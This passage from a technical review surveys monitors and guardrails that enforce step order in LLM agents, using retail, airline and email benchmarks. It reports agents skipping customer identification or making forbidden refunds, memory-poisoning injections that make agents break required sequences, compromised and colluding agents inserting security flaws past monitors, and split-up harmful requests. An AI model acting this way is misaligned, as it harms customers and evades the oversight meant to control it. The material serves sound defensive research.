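3. The bank receives the request with that key and sends $500, but its acknowledgement gets lost. The record stays in the prepared state.
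4. The agent asks for authorization again. CapLease finds the existing record for this action and confirmation, and does not create another.
5. The retry goes out with the original key. The bank recognises the key and returns the earlier receipt without sending more money.
6. CapLease checks the receipt and changes the state to *committed*, which uses up the authorization.

CapLease derives the key from the stored record, so the model never has to remember it. Restoring the agent's checkpoint doesn't change that record, as long as the ledger holding it is outside the checkpoint.

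If the user withdraws permission while the record is in the issued state, the transfer cannot start. Once the record is in the prepared state, the money may already have been sent, so CapLease continues with the existing key instead of treating the transfer as cancellable.

### An ordinary ledger did equally well

CapLease gives the agent's software a signed document that describes the authorization. To test whether this document matters, Xu and colleagues built a Server Ledger with the same records and the same three states. With this ledger, the agent's software receives only a reference to the record and has to ask the server about each operation.

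They ran both designs on all 282 actions. The tests included repeated requests for authorization, eight workers trying to use one authorization at once, retries after crashes and repeated confirmations. Neither design allowed an extra action in any test. The matching results are expected because the two designs have identical records and transitions, and they show that the protection came from the lasting record, not the token's format.

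Four published defences lacked such a record, and each allowed a fresh authorization in all 282 matched workflows. Three of them, Progent, PACT and AIRGuard, check whether an agent may take an action and were not designed to count how often it uses a permission. The fourth, SUDP, issues single-use grants. It blocked a second use of the same grant but issued another grant for the same confirmation.

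The extra work takes only 0.92 milliseconds on average per authorization. But a refusal can leave a task unfinished. In a test of 100 tasks under attack, agents safely completed 9 without structured feedback on the refusal, 37 with it, and 55 when they also used the stated reason to make a new plan.

### What the guarantee assumes

The receiving service has to honour the idempotency key. When Xu and colleagues used a service that didn't, duplicate effects reappeared, because CapLease could limit how many operations it let through but couldn't detect whether an interrupted one had already happened. Many services may not honour keys. In Li's simulated services, only two of the eleven kinds of action that could cause duplicates originally accepted one, and Li suspects that the proportion is lower in many real services.

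The ledger must also survive crashes without reverting to an earlier state, and its updates must be atomic. A confirmation must keep the same identifier across retries, because showing the user the same dialog under a new identifier can turn one decision into two authorizations.

CapLease also has to recognize when two actions are the same, even if the requests format an amount differently or name the same account in different ways. Xu and colleagues wrote rules for each tool and tried them on 324 pairs of equivalent calls and 324 pairs with different effects. The number of equivalent pairs that the test missed fell from about 45 (13.9%) to 3 (0.9%). It never treated calls with different effects as the same, an error that could let an approval for one cover the other. The pairs covered 27 high-risk tools, and an operator with other tools would need to write and check new rules.

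CapLease depends on accurate information about the tools and the source of each request. With correct information, none of 9,584 security test cases led to an unsafe action. When the researchers mislabelled state-changing tools as read-only, 9,302 cases did. The ledger can limit an authorization to one use, but it cannot detect that a wrong label allowed the action.

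## Experiments with required steps skipped or done out of order

An agent can skip a required step even when nothing has crashed and nobody is attacking it. *τ-bench*, the predecessor of τ²-bench, makes it possible to count how often this happens. Its 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, like those in its successor, require the agent to help a simulated customer while following a written company policy.

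*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* used these tasks to test a monitor called Agent-C. Without any guardrail, three open-weight Qwen3 models followed the policy in 37.79% of tasks on average. In the same setting, two closed models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, averaged 80.56%. All five models date from 2025.

These averages also include 34 tasks the researchers added, in which the customer tries to get something the policy forbids. On the 165 ordinary tasks, the averages are about 32% for the open-weight models and 86% for the closed ones. With no attacker involved, the closed models broke the policy in 7–8% of retail tasks and about 30% of airline tasks.

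### A rule with the word "before"

The retail policy requires the agent to identify the customer, by email or by name and postcode, before doing anything else. In one example of reordering, a customer gives an order number and asks to exchange two tea kettles. An agent running on Qwen3-8B looked up the order and disclosed details of it to the customer without first identifying them.

Agent-C lets a developer write such a requirement as a "before" rule. If *P* is the step that needs protection and *Q* is the step that must precede it, the rule is:

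∀*t*: call(*t*) = *P* ⇒ ∃*t*′ < *t*: call(*t*′) = *Q* ∧ *φ*

In words, whenever the agent calls *P*, it must have called *Q* earlier, and condition *φ* must hold. Here *P* is the order lookup and *Q* is the identification. Condition *φ* has three parts: the identification succeeded, the order exists, and the order belongs to the identified customer. The last part is a form of binding. Without it, Ana could identify herself and then ask for the details of Ben's order.

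Agent-C checks a proposed call in several steps:

1. It appends the call to the record of the run so far.
2. It fetches any facts the rules mention, such as the owner of the order, from the shop's database.
3. It translates the record and the rules into logical formulas and passes them to Z3, a program that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true together.
4. If they can, the call goes ahead. If not, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another.
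5. If the model runs out of attempts, Agent-C puts an error message in the record, which the model sees at the next step.

The solver looks for a way to continue the run that satisfies every rule. If none exists, the run already contains a mistake that later steps cannot repair, and one of Schneider's security automata would halt the program at the same point. Requiring every continuation to satisfy the rules would be too strict, because an agent can always misbehave later.

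With Agent-C, the same Qwen3-8B model again tried to look up the tea kettle order first. Identifying the customer afterwards would not have satisfied the rule, so the solver found no valid continuation and Agent-C rejected the call. The model then identified the customer by name and postcode and completed the exchange.

With open-weight models, Agent-C can interrupt a call while the model is generating it and restart from the beginning of the function name or of a single argument. Providers of closed models do not expose the probabilities this requires, so the model has to regenerate the whole call. Both methods gave full conformance, but regenerating whole calls used more tokens and, with Qwen3-8B, lowered retail task success from 42.11% to 36.52%.

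### Comparison with two other guardrails

The researchers compared Agent-C with two existing guardrails, AgentSpec and DynaGuard. In AgentSpec, developers write rules that each have a trigger, a condition and a response. DynaGuard uses a second language model to judge the agent's calls against the policy, written in plain English.

| Guardrail | Average conformance, three Qwen3 models | Retail success, Qwen3-32B | Airline success, Qwen3-32B |
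|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.79% | 25.52% | 17.33% |
| DynaGuard | 73.8% | 9.57% | 17.01% |
| AgentSpec | 82.27% | 37.39% | 38.67% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.31% | 35.83% |

DynaGuard made the agent more compliant but less useful on retail tasks, and it rejected many calls in the tea kettle task. Agent-C had the highest success rate in most comparisons, although AgentSpec was slightly ahead on airline tasks with Qwen3-32B. For the two closed models, Agent-C raised the success rate by 1.5 to 4.8 percentage points.

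The success figures favour guardrails somewhat, because a task counts as a success only if the agent also followed the policy. If an agent without a guardrail completes the exchange but looks up the customer's order too early, it scores zero. Some of the gain may therefore come from tasks that the agent was already completing, but with steps in the wrong order.

Agent-C also takes time. With Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took 480 seconds on average, compared with 333 seconds without a guardrail.

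### What the 100% covers

The researchers prove that Agent-C never lets through a call that breaks its rules, so 100% conformance is expected. The figure doesn't show that the rules cover everything the company wants. If a developer forgot the rule about identifying customers, Agent-C could still report full conformance to the remaining rules while disclosing Ben's order to Ana.

A "before" rule alone also allows replay. "Pay only after approval" permits V A P P, since the approval comes before both payments. Agent-C's language can forbid the second payment with a separate rule against paying the same refund twice, but someone has to think to write that rule.

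Confirmations are another weak point. The researchers gave the agent an extra tool that records a customer's approval, so that rules can require one. But the agent calls this tool itself, so if it records an approval the customer never gave, the solver will still find the required step in the record.

Several of the rules concern data rather than order. One requires refunds to go to the original payment method or to a gift card already on the account. In one of the hostile tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to refund a credit card purchase to the customer's PayPal account, which the policy forbids regardless of the steps that came before. The conformance figures combine both kinds of violation, so they do not measure how often agents get the order wrong.

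In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) added four simple checks that run before calls to the airline tools in τ²-bench. Only one check concerned order, requiring the agent to read a record before changing it. With GPT-4o mini, task success rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, but nearly all of the gain came from a different check, which tested whether a booking was eligible for cancellation given its fare, timing, insurance and flights already taken. With the newer GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, and the checks blocked at least one call in 43 of 250 runs. Reddy and colleagues call the GPT-5.2 result suggestive because they did not repeat it.

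### Longer procedures and newer models

Identifying the customer before acting is a single prerequisite. Some policies prescribe a whole procedure, and these seem to be harder to enforce.

In *PolicyGuide*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) measured the share of policy requirements that belong to an ordered workflow in three τ²-bench domains. It was 3.6% in retail, 4.7% in airline and 54.0% in telecom, where the agent has to diagnose a fault, tell the customer what to try, and verify the result. Agent-C was tested on retail and airline tasks from the same benchmark family, so its results are probably better evidence about single prerequisites than about long procedures.

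Kang and colleagues compared two kinds of help for a GPT 5.4 agent. PolicyGuard reads the whole conversation but acts only when the agent tries to change the database. PolicyGuide turns the policy into a flow chart, tracks the agent's position in it, and gives the agent the next required step before each reply. The table gives the share of tasks the agent completed correctly in all four attempts.

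| Domain | No guardrail | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 0.460 | 0.580 | 0.620 |
| Retail | 0.596 | 0.605 | 0.614 |
| Telecom | 0.193 | 0.202 | 0.614 |

PolicyGuard barely helped in telecom, even though it is history-aware. An agent that gives the customer instructions before diagnosing the fault has not changed any database, so PolicyGuard has no tool call to block. PolicyGuide does better partly because it intervenes earlier and partly because it uses a flow chart. On 40 telecom tasks, it scored 0.675 with the flow chart and 0.350 with the plain policy text, checking equally often in both cases.

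These scores measure whether the agent finished the job, so PolicyGuide may also raise them by telling the agent what to do. It offers weak protection against a persistent agent, because it blocks the first unauthorized change after each customer message but lets the change through if the agent immediately tries again.

Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, isolated order more directly. They gave seven open-weight models artificial workflows with tools that do simple arithmetic, so the models needed no knowledge of shops or airlines. They scored each run separately for choosing the right branch, using the right arguments, making the right number of calls and keeping the right order. Every model did worst on the overall order of calls, passing between 11.1% and 68.6% of those checks. The models passed between 74.1% and 100% of the checks on arguments stated in the prompt.

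Checking only the final answer would often miss these faults. DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed only 15.3% of the checks on overall order but gave the correct answer in 94.4% of runs. The low scores do not mean that most of these runs would have caused harm, because the researchers took the required order from a reference run, and some of the violations came from agents sending several calls at once when they should have sent them one after another.

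### What to do after blocking a call

A monitor can block an early refund, but the customer still needs the money. Elkoussy and Perez tested two responses to a violation. In the first, the monitor blocked the call with a warning but let it through if the agent repeated it unchanged. This raised the overall compliance score for five of the seven models. In the second, the monitor ended the run after three violations of the same rule. Six models scored lower this way than with warnings, and three scored lower than with no enforcement, because an agent cannot complete its remaining steps after the run ends.

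In *MENTOR*, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) found that agents often keep repeating a blocked call when a guardrail only refuses it. Their monitor, MENTOR, returns the rule that the call would break and suggests a call that would make progress. For example, if the agent tries to book a trip before checking the distance, MENTOR suggests checking the distance first and supplies the arguments for that call. It also blocks the agent from finishing while a required step is missing, up to a limit on the number of calls.

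The MENTOR study compared MENTOR with AgentSpec and DynaGuard on four open-weight models, two of which, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4, are newer than those in the Agent-C study. With Gemma 4 on retail tasks adapted from τ²-bench, all five attempts succeeded in 16% of tasks without a guardrail, 19% with either AgentSpec or DynaGuard, and 40% with MENTOR. With GPT-5.4 mini, MENTOR raised the share from 21% to 40%. The AgentSpec rules came from the same automatic translation process as MENTOR's, so better rules are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

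That translation can introduce errors. For the main results, Claude Opus 5 turned each manual into formal rules, wrote test runs to check them, and revised the rules where the two didn't match. Anand and colleagues report that weaker models produced worse rules, and that rules that match the test runs may still miss requirements. MENTOR checks only tool calls, so it also can't stop an agent from telling a customer something too early.

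Even these newer studies did not test agents running on models as recent as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, which Li used in the experiments on retries. Stronger models may skip fewer steps, but there is little direct evidence of this yet.

### Guardrails for order in company software

American Express describes a similar control, "Tool Sequence Guardrails", in *Improving Correctness in Agentic AI with Execution Guardrails* (2026). Before a request reaches the company's systems, a separate layer checks that the required steps are complete, that the request comes at the right point in the workflow, and that the agent has not exceeded a limit on repeats. If an agent tries to transfer money before getting approval, the layer blocks the request and reports the missing step. The article gives no measurements and describes a design pattern rather than a particular system in use.

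There are some figures for a toolkit called Strands Agents, from its developers. In Strands Agents' *How Steering Hooks Achieved 100% Agent Accuracy Where Prompts and Workflows Failed*, a library agent has to check that a book has not been recalled before renewing the loan. The test covered six scenarios with 100 runs each:

| Control | Runs passed |
|---|---|
| Short instructions in the prompt | 82.5% |
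| Detailed written procedure in the prompt | 99.8% |
| Checks against a record of earlier calls, plus checks on tone and loan length | 100% |

With short instructions, 43% of the 105 failed runs skipped the recall check. The detailed procedure nearly eliminated the failures without any monitor, though it used about three times as many input tokens as the version with checks. In this test, the detailed procedure was almost as effective as enforcement, but six scenarios are too few to show that either approach would do as well with real customers.

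The example code also has a rule that enforces the right order but lacks binding. Before a renewal, it looks for a successful status check earlier in the run, but it does not confirm that the check was for the same book. If a customer has borrowed two books, a check on the first could therefore allow the agent to renew the second without checking it. Comparing the book identifiers would fix this. For refunds, Strands Agents describes a stricter check, which requires the earlier steps in the correct sequence and also compares the refund request with the order data.

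### Text in long-term memory that changes the order

In the experiments above, agents skipped steps on their own or because a customer pressured them. An attacker can also influence the order of steps through an agent's long-term memory, which stores preferences and past events that the harness adds to the model's input in later sessions.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind CapLease, tested this in *From Storage to Steering* with three models from 2025: GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The tasks used 36 tools sampled from each of two agent frameworks. The researchers had the agent store a text in its memory, then cleared the conversation and gave the agent an ordinary task in a new session, so the text could affect the agent only through its memory. In the tests of order, they counted an attack as successful only if the agent broke a required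 sequence, such as an audit before a transfer.

They repeated the tasks under two control conditions, one with nothing added to the memory and one with a harmless text. The agents never broke the required order in either. With the malicious text, they broke it in more than half of the tasks:

| Model | LangChain | LlamaIndex |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 69.4% | 63.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.1% | 52.8% |
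| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.9% | 66.7% |

The harmless text is a convincing control because it shows that merely having something in memory did not disturb the order. The differences between the models are less informative, because the percentages correspond to between 19 and 25 tasks out of 36, a spread that could be due to chance.

In the standard set-up, the agent's instructions also told it to give stored preferences priority over its default guidelines, which may have made the attack easier. The researchers removed that instruction in a separate test, but only for attacks on the agent's choice of tool. Those attacks still worked at least 94.4% of the time. Attacks on the order of steps were less successful even with the instruction, so removing it might lower their success rate more.

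The malicious text is a kind of prompt injection, and a filter could look for it when the agent stores it. By the later task, though, the agent's record may contain only permitted tool calls in the wrong order, which a check that examines each step separately would miss.

The researchers tested one defence, which keeps the developer's rules and the user's preferences in separate stores and tells the model that the rules take priority. It reduced the success rate of attacks on tool choice to between 2.8% and 8.3% in three of the six combinations of model and framework. In the other three, the attacks still succeeded in 58.3%, 63.9% and 100% of tasks.

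The experiment did not test this defence on the order of steps. It also did not include a "before" rule enforced outside the model, which could be more reliable because it would block a transfer without a prior audit, whatever the agent had read in its memory.

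## Experiments comparing monitors that see one step with monitors that see the run

Agent-C's rules come from a developer who knows in advance what the agent is for. A general-purpose assistant may have to handle tasks as different as paying an invoice and planning a trip, so nobody can write all its rules beforehand. In Sapien, by Tiffany and colleagues, a language model writes a policy for each task before the agent starts, and an automaton enforces it call by call.

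The model that writes the policy reads only the user's request and the tools' documentation, so text planted in an email or a web page can't change the policy. The exception is a request such as "do the tasks on my to-do list", where the model has to write part of the policy after the agent fetches the list. The policy is a pattern of allowed tool calls. It can require one call to follow another, offer a choice of calls, allow repetition, or let two sequences run side by side. It can also store the result of a call and check the arguments of later calls against it.

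For the request "Pay my Acme invoice", the policy has one rule about order, which is that the agent must read the list of invoices before it pays. The policy also blocks payments to any company other than Acme and payments of an amount that isn't on the list.

### Two email tasks in one run

Tiffany and colleagues trace an example in which a user wants the agent to forward an invoice from Acme to accounting and to answer a question from Bob. Each task starts with a search of the inbox, so the policy has this shape:

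(search · forward) ∥ (search · reply)

The dot means "then". The sign ∥ means that the agent may mix the two sequences but has to keep the order within each.

The policy allows any search words, since the agent might look for the invoice under "Acme" or "invoice". A search for "Bob" could therefore belong to either task, so the automaton tracks both possibilities until a later call rules one out.

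| Call | Possibilities that remain |
|---|---|
| Search for "Bob" | result 1 is for the invoice task, or result 1 is for the reply |
| Search for "Acme" | invoice uses result 1 and reply uses result 2, or the other way round |
| Forward email 9 | invoice uses result 2, reply uses result 1 |
| Reply to email 7 | the same, with both tasks complete |

The policy allows the agent to forward email 9 only if that email is Acme's invoice and appears in the result assigned to the invoice task. Both conditions hold only if the invoice task uses result 2, so the automaton drops the other possibility. The reply to email 7 then has to match result 1, and it does.

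Formally, each possibility is a pair (*q*, *ρ*), where *q* is a state of the automaton and *ρ* is the set of stored results. Sapien allows a call if at least one current pair permits it.

Two searches, a forward and a reply can come in twelve orders if we look only at the names of the tools. This policy accepts four of them, while a list of the three permitted tools accepts all twelve, along with any number of extra calls. Sapien would also refuse a second forward, because the pattern has no place for one, so the policy stops some replays as well as reordering.

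Splicing is harder for Sapien to detect because Tiffany and colleagues assume that tools behave as documented. If a faulty cache answered an email search with another user's emails, Sapien would presumably store them as the genuine result and check later calls against the wrong inbox.

### What a hijacked agent could still do

Security tests usually plant hostile instructions and count how often the agent follows them, so the results depend on both the strength of the policy and the model's own resistance to those instructions. Tiffany and colleagues instead assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent completely, and checked whether the policy allowed any sequence of calls that would reach the attacker's goal.

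The researchers used two benchmarks. AgentDojo has 97 short tasks in simulated office, chat, travel and banking software, and pairing these with its attacker goals gave 949 cases. Toolathlon has 108 longer tasks and more than 600 tools. It has no attacker goals, so they wrote 212 that target tools and data the user's task already needs.

An attack counted as blocked if the policy ruled out a tool the attack needed. It counted as successful if the policy allowed a known attack sequence, or if another model found a permitted route to the goal. The researchers decided the remaining cases by hand. For comparison, they had a model write a plain allowlist of tool names for each task.

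| Benchmark and model | Blocked by allowlist | Blocked by Sapien |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.4% | 93.4% |
| AgentDojo, Claude Opus 5 | 85.8% | 94.8% |
| AgentDojo, Claude Sonnet 5 | 86.8% | 95.2% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 93.2% |
| Toolathlon, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32.4% | 64.6% |

The allowlist does well on AgentDojo because many of the attacks there need a tool that the user's task doesn't. Such attacks are much rarer on Toolathlon, where Sapien blocks twice as many attacks as the allowlist. But on both benchmarks, Sapien leaves about half as many attacks possible as the allowlist does. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the share that remains possible falls from 13.6% with the allowlist to 6.6% with Sapien on AgentDojo, and from 67.6% to 35.4% on Toolathlon.

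More than four fifths of the attacks that got past Sapien depended on the meaning of text, such as the contents of an email or file. A Sapien policy can use a language model to answer a narrow question, such as whether an email fairly summarizes a document. When counting these attacks, the researchers made the pessimistic assumption that the attacker could always get a "yes".

### How much of the gain comes from order

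We can't tell from this comparison how much the order of steps matters, because the allowlist differs from Sapien in several ways at once. It ignores arguments and earlier results as well as order, and the model that writes it doesn't get a second pass to correct its draft, as Sapien's model does.

A version of Sapien with the same argument checks but no rules about order would help separate the effects of the two. It would be awkward to build, though, because many of the argument checks also rely on order. For example, Sapien can't compare a payment with the invoice until the agent has read the invoice.

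The attackers' goals also have little to do with order. One Toolathlon goal is to change a job candidate's rejection to a "strong hire" while the agent compiles interview feedback. This puts a false statement in a file the agent is supposed to write, and the statement would be false at any point in the run. The 64.6% is therefore good evidence that a policy with memory constrains an agent more tightly than a list of tools does, but weak evidence about attacks that depend on order, such as second refunds and early payments.

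### What the policy costs

Agents completed slightly fewer tasks with Sapien. On AgentDojo, they finished one to five fewer of the 97 tasks than agents without a policy. On 20 Toolathlon tasks with four models, they finished 43 of 80 runs, compared with 45 without a policy.

Most of the failures occurred because the model that wrote the policy guessed wrong about data it hadn't seen. In one case, the user wrote "London Luxury Hotel", the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury", and the policy required the longer name. Agents on AgentDojo often failed to recover from such mistakes. Of the 20 tasks in which Sapien refused a call, 11 failed.

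The larger cost is time:

| Mean time per task | No policy | Allowlist | Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolathlon, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 548 s | 577 s | 679 s |
| AgentDojo, range over four models | 12–62 s | 30–62 s | 66–144 s |

Almost none of the delay Sapien adds comes from remembering earlier steps. Its ordinary checks take less than a millisecond per step, while writing the policy takes 148 seconds on an average Toolathlon task. An operator whose agent does the same few jobs every day could write the policies once and avoid most of the delay.

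*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) reports similarly low overhead for a monitor that judges the combined effect of a run's actions. Checks took a median of 24 milliseconds and needed no extra language model calls. In 120 harmful runs with one of the two agents tested, unauthorized effects fell from 52 without the monitor to 6 with it. The agent completed 100 of 120 harmless runs with the monitor, compared with 104 without it.

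The same experiment shows that a record of the run is not enough to detect violations reliably. The full monitor caught 69 of the 80 violations at the test points. When the researchers removed the comparison with the restrictions in the user's task, leaving only general warnings about sensitive actions, the monitor caught 30 of the 80 and raised more false alarms. The runs were scripted variants of a small number of templates, so the exact rates may not carry over to other tasks.

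### Language models that read one message or the whole run

Many operators use a language model as the monitor because it can judge requests that nobody has written a rule for. Pramod and colleagues tested such monitors on about 6,200 transcripts, most of which involved split-up requests or prompt injection. Each monitor gave a suspicion score from 1 to 10, and the researchers set the alarm threshold so that at most 10% of harmless transcripts raised an alarm.

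The table gives the share of harmful transcripts that three monitors caught, all running on Gemma 4 26B.

| What the monitor read | What it judged | Split-up requests | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message | the action in that message | 78.4% | 81.5% |
| The whole run so far | the agent's current action | 94.3% | 99.7% |
| The whole run so far | the purpose of the tasks together | 95.6% | no usable threshold |

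Memory helped a lot when the monitor judged the agent's action, but it didn't help against prompt injection when the monitor judged the whole conversation. Every transcript in that part of the test contained a planted instruction, including the harmless ones, in which the agent ignored it. The monitor reacted to the instruction whether or not the agent followed it, and even at its strictest setting it flagged 63% of the harmless transcripts.

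For split-up requests, a monitor that read the whole run separated harmful from harmless transcripts better than one that read single messages, on all nine models that ran both kinds of monitor. The longer text hurt the smallest model, Qwen3.5 2B, against prompt injection. Its monitor caught 46% when it judged actions with the whole run in view, compared with 59% when it read single messages.

A monitor with no memory caught 78% of split-up requests. In many of these transcripts, some of the agent's actions look bad without any context, such as logging in with stolen passwords. Ana's second payment doesn't look bad on its own, so the 78% result doesn't show that the monitor would catch replay attacks.

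Pramod and colleagues didn't reorder the steps of any transcript and compare the scores. Their closest test was the harder set, which inserted harmless requests between harmful ones. The share of attacks caught fell by at most five percentage points on either of the two models that ran every monitor, so spacing out the harmful requests did little to hide the attacks.

### Alarms that come too early

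Pramod and colleagues checked whether a monitor's first alarm fell between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the harmful goal. An alarm after completion is too late to prevent the harm, and a monitor that raises an alarm at the first message of every run would also be useless.

For split-up requests on Gemma, the whole-run monitor that judged actions met this standard in 43% of harmful transcripts, and the single-message monitor in 33%. But these figures use the threshold that gave each monitor its best timing, which an operator couldn't know in advance. With a threshold fixed beforehand on other transcripts, the whole-run monitor fell to 21%, while the single-message monitor stayed at 33%. On Qwen3.6 27B, the whole-run monitor still did slightly better, at 40% to 36%.

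Nearly all the badly timed alarms were early. The researchers examined 21 of them, and 18 concerned preparation, such as drafting a phishing message, which their labels didn't yet count as harm. Many operators would welcome an alarm at that point, but the result still weakens the claim that memory improves timing, at least for these monitors.

Memory also increased alarms on runs in which the agent refused. To test this, the researchers cut harmful transcripts at the first harmful step and had the agent decline it. On Gemma, the single-message monitor raised an alarm on 28% of these runs, the whole-run monitor that judged actions on 47%, and the whole-run monitor that judged overall purpose on 95%. The last of these often treated the refusal itself as evidence of a plot. These alarms have some basis, since the user did ask for something harmful, but they take up reviewers' time on runs where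 the agent had already done the right thing.

### When memory makes no difference

*ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) compared two monitors that ran on the same model, GPT-5 Nano. One judged each action alone, and the other, called a guardian, also received the agent's earlier messages. Both watched GPT-5.4 agents working on software. A single compromised agent tried to add a security flaw in one condition, and two agents cooperated to add one in the other.

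| Monitor | One compromised agent succeeded | Two cooperating agents succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 30% |
| Each action alone | 12% | 30% |
| Guardian with history | 12% | 34% |

With 50 runs per condition, the 95% confidence interval around the 12% is about 6% to 24%, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from memory, though there is no sign of a large one. Memory may have been unnecessary against a single agent, because adding a flaw to a program often looks suspicious on its own.

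When there were two agents, the guardian kept a separate history for each, but the flaw existed only in their combined work. Hagag and colleagues attribute the failure to actions that look harmless one at a time. The guardian probably did no better because its histories were separate, although the experiment didn't include a guardian with a shared history.

The monitors also raised similar numbers of false alarms. Across 50 harmless tasks, the one without memory wrongly blocked 27 actions and the guardian 31. The agents usually found another way to do the work, and neither monitor measurably reduced the number of tasks completed. A much higher threshold reduced the wrong blocks to three and four, but a compromised agent then succeeded in about 30% of runs.

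Like the misuse benchmark, *ORBIT* varies who attacks and what the monitor can read. It doesn't vary the order of a fixed set of steps.

### The cost of reading everything again

The automata in rule-based monitors update a small state after each step. A language model that judges the whole run normally has to read it again each time. Suppose a run has *N* messages of *ℓ* tokens each (tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads). Checking every message alone means reading *Nℓ* tokens in total. Rereading the run at every message means reading

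*ℓ*(1 + 2 + … + *N*) = *ℓN*(*N* + 1)/2.

In a run of 100 messages of 200 tokens each, a monitor that rereads the whole run after every message processes 1,010,000 tokens, while one that reads only the newest message processes 20,000. Pramod and colleagues note that the gap is usually smaller in practice, partly because a monitor doesn't have to run after every message.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory*, propose a compromise called ShadowMem. One component, *M*, keeps short notes on whatever matters for security, and another, *J*, judges the next action from the notes:

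*mₜ* = *M*(*mₜ*₋₁, *sₜ*₋₁)  
verdict on *aₜ* = *J*(*aₜ* | *mₜ*)

Here *mₜ* stands for the notes before action *aₜ*, and *sₜ*₋₁ for the latest exchange. If the notes stay short, total computation grows in proportion to the length of the run. In tests on chains of tool calls that look harmless individually but cause harm together, ShadowMem reduced the attackers' success rate from 100% to 8.3%. Agents still scored 94.4% on harmless work, and the defence used about 7,000 extra tokens per task. Both components ran on a small model with 4 billion parameters.

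These attacks build up harm over several calls, so the result is closer to the evidence on split-up requests than to a test of order. Detecting a replayed approval would depend on whether ShadowMem's notes record that the approval has already been used. ShadowMem learns what to write down through training, so someone would have to test whether it records this.

An operator can also reserve the reading that takes the most compute for suspicious cases. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) describes a monitor that gives most traffic a local score, which takes little compute, and compares different contexts only when something stands out. With a 100-fold background of ordinary traffic, it caught 65.8% of attack campaigns at a false-alarm rate of 1.47%, while the best standard monitor caught 55% at the same rate. The gain was larger with less background traffic.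 A rate of 1.47% still means about 147 false alarms for every 10,000 harmless cases, which may be too many for a busy service to review.

A monitor that reads one run from beginning to end would miss some steps of an attack that is spread over several contexts. Splicing also crosses from one session to another, but binding each approval to its refund is an easier remedy than comparing sessions.

Some monitors with memory need very little compute. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) builds an automaton from recorded runs, checks each new run in 0.006 milliseconds, and raises an alarm when the run keeps returning to the same states or visits too few different ones. At its strictest setting on one set of programming tasks, it raised no false alarms but caught only 11.3% of failing runs. On the retail tasks of τ²-bench, the automaton was too coarse and raised too many alarms. The experiment tested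 detection of agents that get stuck, not attacks, and counting repeated states would do little to detect V P A, which repeats nothing.

Giving a monitor more history can't help when a violation shows only in a comparison between runs, as with the confidential interview in the scheduling example. Pandey and colleagues suggest changing what the agent sees here instead. If the agent writes its offer of meeting times from the free slots alone, the reason for a busy block can't influence the offer. This requires an extra execution, and the agent loses any legitimate use it could have made of the missing information.

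### Experiments that keep the content fixed

Measuring the effect of order alone requires pairs of runs that differ only in the order of their steps. In *Agent Safety from Within*, Jiao and Anderson (2026) built similarly matched pairs to study a different question. The messages and the final tool call in each pair were identical byte for byte. Only the description of the called tool differed, which made the call safe in one version and unsafe in the other.

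Three guard models, which are language models trained to label content as safe or unsafe, were given the complete runs. They ranked the unsafe run in each pair as more dangerous no more often than chance. On other pairs, which differed in openly harmful content, they ranked more than 70% correctly. A monitor can therefore receive all the relevant text and still fail to identify the unsafe run.

The models' internal activity still contained the information, and a simple measurement of it ranked up to 94% of the tool pairs correctly. Jiao and Anderson used this to build a monitor called TACIT, which reads a model's internal states without generating text. Averaged over six benchmarks, its most refined version scored 86.2 out of 100 on a measure that weights safe and unsafe runs equally, while the best existing guard scored 62.3. When they left each benchmark out of the training data in turn,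 TACIT scored 65.7 and the guard scored 61.1, so most of the gain depended on training with similar runs. TACIT was also faster than the guards. However, the tests scored finished runs, and a shop would need the verdict before the payment.

*ChronosAttack* (2026) varies order, but it tests agents, not monitors. It changes the order in which tool results arrive and checks whether the agent's decision changes. Since a model's decisions may vary even when nothing has changed, the paper compares how often decisions differ between orders with how often they differ between repeated trials of the same order. Only the excess over the same-order rate counts as an effect of order. The paper measures how far an order has changed by counting the pairs of results whose relative order is reversed. V P A differs from V A P by one pair, and P A V differs from it by three.

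The paper's defence summarises each result separately and presents the summaries in a fixed order before the agent decides. This makes sense when order shouldn't matter, such as when an agent compares three hotels' prices. It would be risky for refunds unless the summaries included the times, because a fixed order would hide whether the approval came before or after an edit to the amount.

Researchers could use the same design to test monitors, by showing a monitor V A P and V P A with identical wording and comparing any difference in its verdicts with the variation between repeated trials. The result for a per-step check is known in advance, because it sees the same individual steps in both runs. Xiao and colleagues' four constructed runs are a small test of this kind for rule-based monitors with memory. The experiments on split-up requests and prompt injection don't show how often a language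 model that reads the whole run would notice that the payment came before the approval.
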